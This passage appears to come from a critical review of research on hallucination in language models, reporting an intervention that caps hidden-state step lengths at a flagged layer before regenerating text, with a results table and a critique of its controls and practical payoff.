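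Jeong and colleagues do intervene. They find the token and layer with the highest alarm score, return to that token, and let the model write the rest again. At the chosen layer, they limit the step within the 16 directions to 1.05 times its typical length earlier in the text, and leave all other directions alone. They compared this with simply rewriting the text, and with applying the same limit at a random layer. Averaged over the five models, the percentages of hallucinated answers were:

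| Task | Original | Rewriting only | Limit at random layer | Limit at chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 14.4 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| General prompts | 10.1 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Summaries | 43.7 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 42.0 |
| Dialogue | 46.2 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 40.5 |

The chosen layer gave the lowest rate for every model and task, which is the best evidence in these papers that the path has some influence on errors. But rewriting alone accounts for about half of the average reduction.

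The random-layer control does not rule out another explanation. The limit acts only on unusually long steps, so it probably changes the state more at a layer chosen for its burst than at a random one. A better control would make a change of the same size at a different layer. Another would use one fixed layer for each model, because the chosen layer often hardly varied. In Qwen2.5's answers to questions, the alarm flagged layer 1 for every hallucination that the detector caught.

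They also rewrote only answers already labelled as hallucinations, so the procedure could not spoil a correct one. In practice, the detector would determine which answers to rewrite. Out of 1,000 of Llama 3's answers, it would flag about 89 hallucinations and 277 correct answers. If rewriting fixed 49% of those hallucinations, as it did for the labelled ones, it would fix about 43 answers. Spoiling 16% of the flagged correct answers would cancel the benefit.
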